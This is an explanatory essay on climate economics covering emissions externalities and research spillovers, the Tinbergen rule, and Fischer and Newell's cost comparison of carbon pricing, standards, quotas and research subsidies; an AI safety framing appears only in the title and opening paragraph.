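# Two market failures in climate economics: the best mix of research subsidies and regulation, and what it implies for AI safety

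## What are the two market failures?

Anyone funding work to reduce the risks of advanced AI has to divide the money between AI safety research (technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not) and AI governance (laws, standards, oversight and agreements that constrain how people build and use AI). Climate economists have worked for decades on a choice that looks similar, between paying for research into clean technology and restricting emissions. They have used models to quantify this choice, and they usually recommend doing both.

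That answer is based on two market failures. A market failure occurs when people each act sensibly for themselves but end up with a worse result than they could have had by acting together. Markets produce too much carbon dioxide because emitters do not pay for the damage. They also produce too little research because most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.

### The emissions externality

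An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in the decision. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, give the example of a factory whose owner pays for labour and steel, and so uses only as much of them as the work needs. Polluting the air costs the owner nothing, so the owner has no financial reason to limit pollution.

The standard remedy goes back to Arthur Pigou, a British economist of the first half of the twentieth century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society, and proposed that the state could close a gap between the two with "bounties and taxes". His examples were taxes on alcohol and motor cars. Later economists applied the idea to pollution, and a tax equal to the damage from one more unit of pollution is now called a Pigouvian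 tax.

Suppose a coal plant emits a million tonnes of CO2 a year and each tonne does $50 of damage. Avoiding the first tonne costs almost nothing, and the cost of avoiding each further tonne rises steadily, to $50 for the 500,000th and $100 for the last. With no policy, the owner cuts nothing and the plant does $50 million of damage a year. If the government charges $50 a tonne, the owner avoids every tonne that costs less than $50 to avoid, which is half of them, and pays the tax on the rest. The cuts cost $12.5 million and prevent $25 million of damage. The tax itself costs society nothing, because it only moves money from the owner to the government. A ban on all emissions would prevent the full $50 million of damage but would also cost $50 million, so society would be no better off than with no policy.

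Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed the conclusions economists had drawn from Pigou's treatment of the smoking factory, partly because a factory and its neighbours can sometimes reach an efficient result by bargaining, without a tax. Bargaining works when there are few parties and their rights are clear. Climate change involves billions of people, many not yet born, and nobody can bring them together to bargain with a power company.

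### Prices, standards and bans

Taxes are only one kind of regulation. A government can set a carbon price, which is a charge on each tonne of CO2, directly as a tax. Or it can cap total emissions, issue tradable permits for that amount and let trading determine the price. It can also impose standards, such as the fuel economy rules for American cars and the efficiency rules for household appliances, or ban a product outright, as many countries did with the pesticide DDT. Pigou did not think taxes and bounties would always be enough. In town planning, where each building affects all the others, he wanted an authority with direct control.

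Economists nevertheless tend to use a carbon price to represent all of this, mainly because of cost. Suppose one plant can cut emissions for $20 a tonne and another for $80. A standard that makes each plant cut 100 tonnes costs $10,000. Under a carbon price of $50, the first plant cuts emissions and the second pays the price on its emissions instead. If the first plant can cut all 200 tonnes at $20 each, the cuts cost only $4,000. The regulator does not need to know which plant can cut emissions more cheaply. Stavins added in a 2010 essay for the environmental magazine Grist that energy use involves millions of separate decisions every day, far more than any set of standards can reach, and that a price also gives firms a continuing reason to look for cheaper ways to cut emissions. A price is also easier to model than a set of rules because it is a single number.

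A model that represents regulation by an ideal carbon price shows regulation at its best, because most real climate regulation is messier than a uniform price. Stavins warned in the same essay against comparing an idealised version of one policy with a real version of another, which he had seen both supporters and opponents of carbon pricing do. Standards also have advantages. Jaffe and colleagues note that an appliance standard saves every buyer the work of comparing purchase prices with future electricity bills, though a standard that is too strict imposes costs on buyers whose circumstances differ from the average.

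### Knowledge spillovers

A firm that develops a better solar cell pays for all the research. Competitors then take the cell apart and learn from it, and competition pushes the price below what the cell is worth to customers. A knowledge spillover is the part of a discovery's value that goes to people other than the inventor who paid for the research. Appropriability is the share that the inventor captures.

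Pigou had already discussed both problems together. In one passage, he listed activities that benefit people who do not pay for them, including lighthouses, the prevention of factory smoke, and scientific research, which he ranked "most important of all".

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why markets underinvest in research in particular. He treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to produce for profit. Research is risky because nobody can predict what it will find, and insurance doesn't help because a firm that is paid when its project fails has less reason to make it succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow thought this was an imperfect solution.

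Information is also hard to sell. A buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents only partly solve this. Arrow gives the example of someone who discovers, through elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that property. But a second inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is everyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No patent law that a court could administer would let the discoverer charge all of them.

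Even a perfect patent would leave a problem, because a discovery costs nothing extra to use again. Society gains most if everyone uses it for free, but then the inventor earns nothing. Any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps some people from using the discovery. Arrow concluded that private firms would underinvest in research, most severely in basic research, whose results are used only in other research. He also concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to pay for part of the research.

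Estimates of appropriability are low. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers kept only a tiny part of the social returns to technological advance between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the share at about 2.2 percent.

Business stealing has the opposite effect to spillovers. A firm may do research mainly to take customers from a rival, and the rival loses what the firm gains this way. If this effect were large enough, firms would do too much research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, separated the two effects by comparing American firms that work on similar technologies with firms that sell in the same markets. Spillovers were clearly larger. Additional research returned about 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm that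 did it. These figures are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because they measure the return on extra spending and his measures a share of the whole gain. Both studies cover research in general rather than clean energy.

### Learning by doing, and two kinds of subsidy

Learning by doing is the fall in a technology's cost as firms produce more of it. Manufacturers learn from production how to waste less material and run their lines faster, so costs can keep falling after the research is over. A firm that keeps its lessons to itself has every reason to produce more now to lower its later costs, so learning by doing is not automatically a market failure. The externality arises when rivals pick up the lessons without paying.

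Buyers also create spillovers. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* (2004), a companion chapter by the same three economists, describes how a person who sees a neighbour's new device working finds it safer and easier to try one. The neighbour took the risk of trying it first but isn't paid for the demonstration. Some products also become more useful as other people adopt compatible ones. A car that runs on a new fuel is a poor purchase while filling stations sell only petrol, and companies have little reason to build stations for the new fuel until people drive cars that use it.

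Knowledge spillovers from research are a reason to subsidize research, and spillovers from production and use are a reason to subsidize deployment. A research subsidy is public money that pays part of the cost of research and development, through tax credits, matching grants or work in public laboratories. A deployment subsidy is public money for building or using an existing clean technology, such as a tax credit for wind power. In its budget request for 2004, the US government proposed spending about $1.3 billion on climate-related energy research and a similar amount on deployment.

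Deployment subsidies have three weaknesses. Part of the money goes to people who would have bought the equipment anyway, a problem that grows as the technology becomes common. A subsidy for efficient cars also gives nobody a reason to drive less, whereas a charge on emissions does. And a government that backs one design heavily may entrench it and keep out a better one. Jaffe and colleagues found no good way to avoid this last problem, because concentrating production on a few designs cuts costs fastest but can also leave a government stuck with the wrong one. Because training scientists takes years, a sudden increase in research subsidies goes partly into higher salaries for existing scientists unless the government also pays for training.

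Missing information further reduces both research and adoption. Investors know less about a new technology than its developer does, so they discount the developer's promises. A landlord has less reason to pay for insulation if the tenant gets the savings on heating. But missing information can't fully explain low adoption. When the US Department of Energy sent university engineers to audit small and medium-sized firms for free, the firms carried out only about half of the energy-saving projects the engineers recommended.

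### How the failures compound

Clean technology suffers from both failures, so markets leave it "doubly underprovided", as Jaffe and colleagues put it in a 2005 *Ecological Economics* article. The article makes this argument without a formal model, but the coal plant example is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose an inventor finds a way to halve the cost of every emissions cut at the plant, and the plant is the only customer. Its owner would pay at most what the invention saves on emissions cuts and tax combined. Suppose the inventor collects a fifth of that saving.

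| Tax per tonne | Tonnes cut, old technology | Tonnes cut, new technology | Owner's yearly saving from the invention | Inventor's yearly reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 100,000 | 200,000 | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| $50 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

Without a tax, the invention is worthless to the owner. With a tax at a fifth of the proper level, the inventor's market is a twenty-fifth of the size it would be under the proper tax, because the owner saves less on each tonne and applies the invention to fewer tonnes. The inventor then loses four-fifths of what remains to the spillover.

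Suppose the research costs the equivalent of $5 million a year. At the $50 tax, it would bring society $12.5 million a year, but no firm would do it for a reward of only $2.5 million. A subsidy covering half the cost would be just enough to close the gap. At the $10 tax, the government would have to cover nearly the entire cost. The invention would then bring society only $4.5 million a year, less than it cost, because the plant would still emit four-fifths of its carbon dioxide. Weak regulation therefore lowers both the social value of clean research and the private reward for it, at least until regulation tightens.

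Research takes years to produce results, so an inventor cares about the carbon price a decade from now. A government cannot commit its successors to a carbon price, but it can pay for research today. Jaffe and colleagues therefore favor leaning somewhat more on technology policy, though they still expect a price or cap on emissions to be the most important single part of an efficient strategy. They also caution that if clean research draws scientists away from other fields, society loses the spillovers those fields would have produced.

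Stavins concluded in Grist that two market failures require two policy instruments. This applies the Tinbergen rule, the principle that meeting several independent policy targets takes at least as many independent instruments. David Popp argued in a 2019 policy proposal for The Hamilton Project that even a sufficient carbon price would leave knowledge spillovers in place. He added that proving a new energy technology works commercially can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which shuts out small firms.

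### Experiment and evaluate

Even if subsidies can help in principle, a government still has to choose which technologies to subsidise, and the American record up to 2004 was mixed. Jaffe and colleagues cite one study that found enormous waste in the breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s, and another that found significant benefits from solar cell research in the same period. The US National Research Council reviewed two decades of government research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels and found only a handful of highly valuable programmes, but their benefits justified the cost of the whole portfolio. The successful programmes tended to involve many firms rather than a single contractor, though Jaffe and colleagues are cautious about this pattern because the cases are few and luck plays a large part.

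They advise trying several kinds of technology policy, expecting some to fail, and using the failures to improve or close particular programmes. That requires agencies to collect data in a standard form from the day a project starts, which most had resisted doing. It also requires judging failed projects fairly, since research that failed because natural gas turned out to be cheap may still have been worth funding when future gas prices were unknown.

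Jaffe returned to the subject nearly twenty years later, when governments were also using loan guarantees, green banks (public lenders for clean energy), demonstration projects and regional technology hubs. In *Innovation Market Failures and the Design of New Climate Policy Instruments*, Armitage, Bakhtian and Jaffe (2023) matched each of these tools to the market failures it might correct. They repeated the earlier call for evaluation, this time partly to find out which market failure is actually holding a technology back.

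## Why do two failures call for two instruments?

The rule that Stavins applied to climate policy comes from Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who became the first director of his country's Central Planning Bureau in 1945. Economists usually take government policy as given and use a model to predict employment or prices. A planner instead starts with the employment and prices the government wants, and has to find the tax rates and spending that would produce them. Tinbergen (1959) called these means "the unknowns of the problem".

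Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, treated this as a system of equations. In the simplest case, each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown. With two targets and one instrument, usually no setting of the instrument satisfies both equations. Two instruments generally give exactly one solution. Three give many, so the government can pick the cheapest.

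The instruments also have to be independent. Suppose one unit of the first instrument raises the two targets by *a* and *c*, and one unit of the second raises them by *b* and *d*. The government can reach any pair of targets only if *ad* − *bc* is not zero. If it is zero, using the second instrument has the same effects as using more or less of the first, so adding it does not let the government reach any new pair.

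### A project that needs a subsidy

Suppose a research project costs $10 million. The resulting invention would eliminate 240,000 tonnes of CO2 that emitters have no other way to avoid, and using it would cost them nothing. Each tonne does $50 of damage, so the invention is worth $12 million to society and the project should go ahead. At the correct carbon tax of $50 a tonne, the invention would also save emitters $12 million in tax. But the inventor would capture only half of that, $6 million, and so would not do the research.

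The government could raise the tax until the project pays. Each extra dollar of tax adds $120,000 to the inventor's reward, which reaches $10 million at a tax of about $83. But every other emitter then pays $83 too. A coal plant like the one in the earlier example, where the cost of avoiding a tonne rises steadily to $100, would cut another 333,000 tonnes a year. Those cuts would cost about $67 a tonne on average but prevent only $50 of damage a tonne. The waste at that one plant would be about $5.6 million every year, compared with a one-time net benefit of $2 million from the project.

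A subsidy of $4 million gets the project done and leaves the tax at $50. Writing *t* for the tax in dollars and *s* for the subsidy in millions of dollars, the government has two conditions to meet:

*t* = 50

0.12*t* + *s* = 10

Under the first equation, emitters pay for the damage they do, and under the second, the inventor breaks even. If *s* is zero, the first equation requires a tax of 50, but the second requires a tax of 83. A tax of 50 and a subsidy of 4 satisfy both. Tinbergen's rule concerns targets, and it applies here because each market failure breaks one condition for an efficient outcome, and restoring that condition becomes a target.

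A subsidy cannot replace the tax either. Without a tax, the government would have to pay the full $10 million, and emitters would still have no financial reason to use the invention or make any other cuts.

The government rarely knows what an individual project is worth, so it can't know that this one needs exactly $4 million. If inventors generally capture half the value of their work, a better rule is to pay half the cost of all research. Inventors then profit from a project exactly when its value to society exceeds its total cost. Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell included an optimal research subsidy of this kind in their model of the electricity industry.

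### Which instrument for which target

With enough instruments, a solution exists, but governments can still adjust them in a way that leads away from it. *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell, 1962) shows how this can happen in a country that wants full employment without inflation and a balance between its payments to and from other countries. The country can change its interest rate and its budget, and each affects both targets.

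Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit. If it tightens the budget to fix the deficit, people spend less on imports, but some of them also lose their jobs. If it then cuts interest rates to restore employment, investors move their money abroad for better returns, and the deficit ends up larger than at the start. Each further round makes things worse. If the country instead raises interest rates to fix the deficit and loosens the budget to restore employment, each round brings it closer to both targets.

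Mundell's assignment rule is to pair each instrument with the target it influences most, relative to the other instrument. A carbon price reaches every emitter immediately and encourages research as a side effect. A research subsidy pays for research immediately and affects emissions later, if the research succeeds. The natural pairing is therefore the carbon price with emissions and the subsidy with research. Reversing it could produce the same kind of spiral. Suppose one ministry raises the carbon tax until there is enough research, and another adjusts research subsidies to keep emissions on target. The high tax cuts emissions too far, so the second ministry reduces the subsidies. Research falls, and the first ministry raises the tax again.

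A carbon price can also serve a third target, revenue. In 2010, three American think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Breakthrough Institute, proposed spending up to $25 billion a year of federal money on energy innovation, with a "very small carbon price" among the ways to pay for it. Stavins objected in Grist that the proposal treated research funding as a substitute for serious carbon pricing. A carbon price just high enough to fund research would leave no instrument devoted to emissions.

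### When the rule misleads

Two policies with different names may be almost the same instrument. In *On the Theory of Macroeconomic Policy*, Tobin (1989) argued that a government cannot use interest rates and the budget to achieve both full employment and stable prices, because both work by raising or lowering total demand. Mundell could use the same two instruments for his targets because international investors respond to interest rates. So whether instruments are independent depends on the targets. For cutting emissions and encouraging research, a carbon tax and a fuel tax based on carbon content would count as one instrument.

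Uncertainty is a reason to use more instruments than the rule requires. Tobin compared policymakers to investors, who spread their money when they don't know which asset will do well. Suppose either of two policies would cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, give or take 4 million. Using each at half strength gives the same expected cut but lowers the typical error to about 2.8 million tonnes if the two errors are unrelated.

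The simple rule also assumes that the government can set every instrument freely. According to Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best, a government that cannot meet one condition for an efficient outcome does not generally do best by meeting the others. Suppose politics holds the carbon tax in the example at $25. The inventor then earns only $3 million and needs a subsidy of $7 million instead of $4 million. In the coal plant example, by contrast, the research was not worth subsidising under a weak tax, because the plant used the invention too little. The right subsidy therefore depends on how widely emitters would use the invention despite the weak tax.

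Economists disagree about what to do with this result. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments should often follow the first-best rules one at a time even when they cannot follow all of them. Lipsey rejected this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) because the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. His earlier *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) also criticised general rules for gradual improvement, partly because the models behind them include only a few of the economy's distortions. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article first published in the *Cato Journal*, dismissed the whole theory as a blackboard exercise that cannot help with real policy. The theory does not prescribe policies by itself, so for climate policy somebody has to estimate how the particular failures interact, and the answer will depend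 on which failures they include.

More instruments also require more staff, data and coordination. Hepburn (2010), in *Environmental policy, government, and the market*, pointed out that governments lack information about firms' costs and that firms lobby for favourable rules. European governments had given firms about €25 billion worth of free emissions permits, which made lobbying very profitable. He therefore wanted governments to ask whether intervening would be better than living with the market failure. In the example, the project's net benefit is $2 million and the subsidy is $4 million. If raising and administering the subsidy cost society more than 50 cents for each dollar paid out, the government would do better not to subsidise the project.

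There may also be more than two failures to correct. Hepburn thought that even a correct carbon price would leave too many failures uncorrected, and the spillovers from production and use described earlier are further examples. A third instrument can then be useful, but it may only add to the cost if another instrument has already solved the problem it targets.

### Subsidies under an emissions cap

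This happens most clearly when a country caps its emissions. Suppose a cap allows 100 million tonnes a year. Power companies emit 60 million tonnes, factories emit 40 million, and a permit to emit one tonne costs $50. The government then subsidises wind farms that replace 10 million tonnes of emissions from coal power, at a cost of $80 a tonne. Power companies sell the 10 million permits they no longer need. The permit price falls, say to $40, until it is cheaper for factories to buy the permits than to keep making their own cuts. Factories now emit 50 million tonnes, and the total is still 100 million.

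The subsidy has replaced factory cuts costing $40 to $50 a tonne with wind power costing $80, which wastes about $350 million a year. Under a fixed carbon tax, the same wind farms would have reduced total emissions, because the tax would not have fallen. The subsidy could still be worthwhile under the cap if wind companies learn from one another or if cheaper wind power leads the government to tighten the cap later. Research subsidies can also remain useful, since they are meant to correct the shortage of research directly, and better technology makes any cap cheaper to meet.

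The European Union's carbon market works differently because its supply of permits, called allowances, is not fixed. Its market stability reserve takes allowances out of future auctions when many are in circulation and releases some when they are scarce. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion so far.

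Under these rules, a wind subsidy can reduce total emissions. If power companies need 10 million fewer allowances, more remain unused, and the reserve can absorb some of them. The EU then cancels those allowances if the reserve is already above the threshold. Otherwise, they stay in the reserve and may return to the market later, in which case the subsidy has only delayed the emissions.

Research subsidies could have the opposite effect because they take years to make clean energy cheaper. If firms expect it to be cheap in the 2030s, they have less reason to save allowances for that decade and may use more of them now. Fewer allowances then enter the reserve, the EU cancels fewer, and total emissions could rise.

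The EU moved to loosen the cancellation rule in 2026. The European Commission had proposed suspending cancellation indefinitely, but the Council and Parliament agreed on 20 October to keep cancellation and raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). Parliament approved the change on 24 November (Adnkronos, *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*), but the Council still had to adopt it formally, so the 400 million threshold remained in force. The new threshold would let the reserve keep up to 300 million more allowances for later use, making a subsidy less likely to lead to cancellations.

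### Does clean research need its own subsidy?

The second instrument need not be a subsidy specifically for clean research. Once the carbon price is right, the inventor of a better battery has the same spillover problem as the inventor of a better drug. A tax credit for all research would help both equally and leave the choice of projects to the market. Jaffe and colleagues note that many economists prefer this approach because they don't want governments to choose which technologies to support.

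The example supports this view only if the inventor expects a tax of at least about $42. If a general subsidy pays half the cost of all research, the inventor has to find $5 million. At a tax of $50, the reward is $6 million, so the project goes ahead without any special treatment. At a tax of $25, the reward is $3 million and the inventor still declines.

Much of Jaffe and colleagues' case for dedicated support applies when the carbon price is too low. They wrote when the United States and much of the world had put off serious climate policy, and thought support for clean technology was justified in those conditions if its benefits exceeded its costs. Even a correct price may not be enough if nobody trusts it to last. Hepburn suggested that a credible price somewhat above or below the right level could work better than a correct one that firms expect to disappear. These arguments do not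 refute the case for general support, because that case assumes a correct price that inventors believe in.

Jaffe and colleagues also doubted that markets would supply the technology needed for a climate catastrophe, even if policy gave the right signals about expected costs. A technology useful only in an unlikely disaster may have no customers in most possible futures, but society may still want it ready. They compared the environment to defence and space, where the government is the customer and so has reason to direct research. This comparison is weaker once a carbon price gives firms a reason to buy clean technology, except for work they have little reason to buy even then, such as collecting and sharing data.

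Hepburn reports that Newell wanted governments to concentrate on fundamental research and other areas that firms ignore. Public money would then go to the research with the weakest private incentives, whether or not it is about clean energy. In models of directed technical change, researchers choose which technology to improve according to profit, so they may keep improving fossil fuel technology simply because it is already ahead. This is another argument for dedicated support for clean energy research.

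## Which single climate policy costs least, and how much does a combination save?

A carbon price was the cheapest of the six policies that Fischer and Newell (2008) compared in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*. Combining it with subsidies for research and for learning by doing produced a small gain instead of a cost. Both results come from a model of the American electricity industry.

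### The model

The industry generates power from coal, natural gas and renewables such as wind, while nuclear and hydroelectric output stays constant. The first stage lasts five years, which gives new inventions time to reach the market. Firms then use them in a second stage of twenty years. During the first stage, renewables firms can pay for research, and they also learn by producing power. Both make renewable power cheaper in the second stage. Coal and gas technology does not improve.

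Each doubling of accumulated research or of accumulated output makes renewable power about 10 percent cheaper. With no policy, its cost falls by 12 percent between the stages, and renewables grow from 3.3 to 4.8 percent of electricity. Appropriability is 0.5, meaning firms capture half the value of what they discover or learn. Fischer and Newell based this value on studies in which research returned roughly twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

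They first applied a carbon price of $7 a tonne in both stages, which cut total emissions by 4.8 percent. They then adjusted each of the other policies until it produced the same cut. Since the climate benefit is the same for every policy, a policy's cost is the combined loss to consumers, producers and the government. The carbon price costs $0.24 billion a year.

An emissions performance standard limits average emissions per unit of electricity, and a renewables quota requires a minimum share of renewable power. Firms can trade credits to meet either one.

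| Policy | Level needed for the 4.8% cut | Favours gas over coal? | Electricity price in first stage | Cost relative to carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | $7 per tonne of CO2 | Yes | +5.3% | 1.00 |
| Emissions performance standard | 765, then 743 tonnes per GWh | Yes | −1.9% | 1.41 |
| Tax on fossil power | 0.83 cents per kWh | No | +9.4% | 1.61 |
| Renewables quota | 6.0%, then 9.6% of power | No | −0.4% | 2.04 |
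| Renewables subsidy | 1.4 cents per kWh | No | −1.5% | 2.47 |
| Research subsidy | 88% of research costs | No | −0.2% | 12.49 |

### Why the other policies cost more

A carbon price reduces emissions in several ways. Coal emits more than twice as much CO2 as gas for the same electricity, so power companies burn less coal and more gas. Electricity becomes more expensive, so people use less of it. Renewables firms earn more for their power, so they produce more and do more research. Each of the other policies leaves out at least one of these incentives, so the remaining ones have to produce more of the reduction.

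The performance standard still favours gas over coal, but it gives people no reason to save electricity. Every unit a firm sells lets it emit a little more, which acts as a subsidy for output and lowers the price of electricity. Firms have to replace more coal to compensate, and the price of an emissions permit rises to $9.50 a tonne.

A tax on fossil power has the opposite weakness. It makes electricity more expensive, so people use less, but the tax is the same for coal and gas. In the first stage, gas output falls by 11.5 percent, whereas it rises under the carbon price. Coal output falls by only 2.7 percent, although replacing coal would save far more CO2.

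The quota provides neither incentive, so almost all of the emissions cut has to come from building renewables. By the second stage, renewables produce about twice as much electricity as they would without the policy, compared with a third more under the carbon price. The renewables subsidy is slightly worse because it makes electricity even cheaper. People then use more electricity, and renewables have to supply the extra.

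A research subsidy alone cuts emissions by only 0.4 percent in the first stage, which lasts five years, and by 5.9 percent in the second. The delay adds no cost, because Fischer and Newell count a tonne the same whenever a firm avoids it. The policy is expensive because it passes up cheap cuts, such as running gas plants instead of coal plants, and has to make up for them with research. Renewable power must become cheap enough to displace fossil power with no other help, so its cost has to fall by an extra 25 percentage points rather than 4. Each doubling of research brings only a 10 percent saving, so research spending has to rise about fortyfold, from $300 million a year to roughly $12 billion.

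These are net costs, and the costs to consumers are different. The carbon price costs consumers $15.5 billion a year, while the government collects $16.4 billion that it could give back to them. The renewables subsidy saves consumers $6.4 billion, at the expense of taxpayers and other power producers. These effects on consumers help explain why governments often avoid the cheapest policy.

The costs are also small compared with the industry's sales of about $307 billion a year in the model. The Breakthrough Institute's *In Defense of Technology-Specific Climate Policies* (2019) disputed the view that technology policies are prohibitively inefficient compared with carbon pricing. Fischer and Newell's figures support the institute's position on the renewables quota for a cut of this size. The quota costs twice as much as the carbon price, but the difference is only about $0.25 billion a year,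 less than a tenth of a percent of sales. The gap would grow with larger cuts, since each further tonne costs more to avoid.

### Adding subsidies to the carbon price

Fischer and Newell then used a separate policy for each market failure. The government should pay a share of research costs equal to one minus appropriability, which is half when firms capture half the value, as in the earlier example. The same reasoning gives a deployment subsidy of only 0.3 cents per kWh for what firms learn by producing. The United States was already paying an incentive of 1.9 cents, so they concluded that learning could hardly justify large subsidies for fairly mature technologies such as wind.

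With both subsidies in place, the carbon price needed for the 4.8 percent cut falls from $7 to $4.50. The package brings a gain of $0.04 billion a year, before counting any climate benefit, compared with a cost of $0.24 billion a year for the carbon price alone.

Most of that $0.28 billion improvement has little to do with climate change. On its own, the research subsidy yields a gain of $0.20 billion a year and the learning subsidy $0.02 billion, because renewables firms do too little research and production without them. The government would have reason to correct this even if CO2 were harmless. But separately, the subsidies cut emissions by only 1.4 and 0.3 percent, so most of the 4.8 percent cut must still come from the carbon price.

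The research subsidy is therefore both the worst single policy and the most valuable addition to a carbon price. A 50 percent subsidy pays for research worth more than it costs. Reaching the emissions target through research alone takes an 88 percent subsidy, and most of the additional research is worth less than it costs. The figure of 12.49 measures how badly research does as a substitute for a carbon price, not the value of clean research.

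### How much depends on the assumptions?

Fischer and Newell repeated the comparison eleven times with different assumptions. The carbon price was always cheapest, though the performance standard tied with it when consumers did not respond to electricity prices at all. The research subsidy was always the most expensive. The ranking of the other policies sometimes changed. For example, the tax on fossil power cost less than the performance standard when consumers responded strongly to prices.

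The size of the gaps is much less certain. Research alone costs 3.49 times as much as the carbon price if firms capture only a quarter of the value of their discoveries. It costs 44.46 times as much if doubling research makes renewable power 7 percent cheaper instead of 10 percent, and 4.52 times as much if doubling makes it 13 percent cheaper. Nobody can measure the productivity of research precisely enough to choose between these numbers.

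Fischer and Newell also limited their conclusions to moderate cuts over the near to medium term from gradual improvements to existing technology. They thought research would probably matter more for deep cuts that depend on breakthroughs, which they did not model. A 4.8 percent cut leaves many cheap ways to reduce emissions unused, but eliminating emissions would require replacing the gas plants as well.

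Firms in the model also know future prices exactly, so they start research as soon as it is profitable. In illustrative results from another model, reported in *Induced technological change and climate policy* (Goulder, 2004), announcing a $25 carbon tax ten years in advance lowered its economic cost by about a third. A carbon price that firms do not expect, or do not believe will last, would cost more than Fischer and Newell estimate.

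### Other models

Stephen Schneider and Lawrence Goulder had reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 1997, using a model of the whole economy to compare carbon taxes and research subsidies. According to a summary by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, a carbon tax alone was the cheapest way to reach a target if research had no spillovers, but adding a research subsidy was cheaper if it did. They also found that subsidies worked better when they covered spillovers from all research, not just research on alternative energy, which supports the economists who prefer a general research subsidy.

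Popp (2006), in *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy*, used a model of the world economy in which warming reduces output, so he could look for the best level of each policy. Fischer and Newell had instead fixed the emissions cut in advance. Popp's best carbon tax was low, rising from about $3 per tonne of CO2 in 2005 to about $20 in 2105. Over 350 years, the tax and research subsidies together were worth $2.43 trillion. The tax alone provided 95 percent of that gain, and research subsidies alone about 10 percent.

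In Popp's model, subsidies raised spending on carbon-free energy research by about 50 percent by 2105, compared with 5 percent for the tax. But the share of energy from carbon-free sources hardly changed under the subsidies, because firms had no new reason to adopt what the researchers found. Popp also accounted for the research lost when scientists leave other work. He had found earlier that about half of the energy research spending of the 1970s and 1980s replaced other research. In the model, if a government ignored this loss and subsidised energy research until it returned no more than ordinary investment, the economy ended up worse off than with no subsidy.

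Popp's research subsidies add only 5 percent to what the tax achieves, while Fischer and Newell's turn a cost into a gain. The results differ partly because Popp counts the damage that each policy prevents and Fischer and Newell do not. If each tonne emitted does $50 of damage, as in the coal plant example, Fischer and Newell's 4.8 percent cut prevents nearly $6 billion of damage a year. The carbon price alone then achieves about 95 percent of the full package's net benefit, even though adding the subsidies saves more than the entire cost of the policy.

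*Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector* (Fischer, Newell and Preonas, 2014) extended the 2008 model by separating conventional renewables from more advanced ones and adding investment in energy efficiency, which consumers may undervalue. A carbon price remained the cheapest single policy, and correcting the shortage of research was still a useful addition. Ambitious renewables quotas and subsidies seemed unlikely to help once the carbon price was high enough. The value of strict efficiency policies depended heavily on how much consumers undervalue energy savings. None of these models lets policy redirect researchers from dirty technology to clean, an effect that can make research subsidies more important.

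### Cheaper solar, wind and batteries

Clean energy costs have fallen much faster since 2008 than in Fischer and Newell's central case. At their rate of 12 percent every five years, renewable power would be about a third cheaper after fifteen years. Wind power has become cheaper by more than that, and solar power and batteries by far more.

Cheaper renewables make every policy in the table less expensive. Fischer and Newell assumed that raising renewables to 10 percent of electricity would require a premium of about 3 cents per kWh, when electricity cost 7.3 cents. At today's costs, a $7 carbon price would probably cut emissions by more than 4.8 percent, and a 10 percent quota would require little or no premium in many places.

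The effect on the ranking depends on why costs fell. If research is more productive than Fischer and Newell assumed, the better guide is their test with more productive research, in which the renewables quota costs only 1.27 times as much as the carbon price and research alone costs 4.52 times as much. If costs fell mainly because of production and research in other countries, American research subsidies may be no more effective than in the original model. In either case, the carbon price probably remains the cheapest single policy, because no other policy encourages gas over coal, lower consumption and more renewables together.

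The model does not include batteries, and it treats a unit of wind power as a perfect replacement for a unit of coal power at any hour. This simplification matters little when renewables supply 5 percent of electricity, but much more when they supply half. In a 2019 proposal for The Hamilton Project, Popp described low-cost storage as one of the main remaining technical challenges. An updated calibration would need to include storage, and the most valuable research might now be on storage rather than on making wind turbines slightly cheaper.

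### Which policies preceded large cuts?

The broadest study of real-world climate policies measured emissions rather than costs. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched for sudden drops in CO2 emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, and found 69 large ones between 2000 and 2020. They compared each country's emissions with what its economy, population, weather and past trend would predict, using other countries as a control group.

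The researchers looked for causes only after they had identified the drops. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had compiled a database of about 1,500 policies that governments adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. The 69 drops averaged 19 percent. The researchers matched 63 of them to at least one policy within about two years, and 70 percent of those 63 coincided with two or more policies.

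Most policies did better in combination. In buildings, emissions fell by an average of about 32 percent after governments combined bans and phase-outs of fossil heating with other policies, compared with 13 percent when they used them alone. Taxes, a category that included emissions trading, were the exception and did about as well or better alone in every sector. In electricity, every successful combination included pricing, either a tax or a cut in fossil fuel subsidies.

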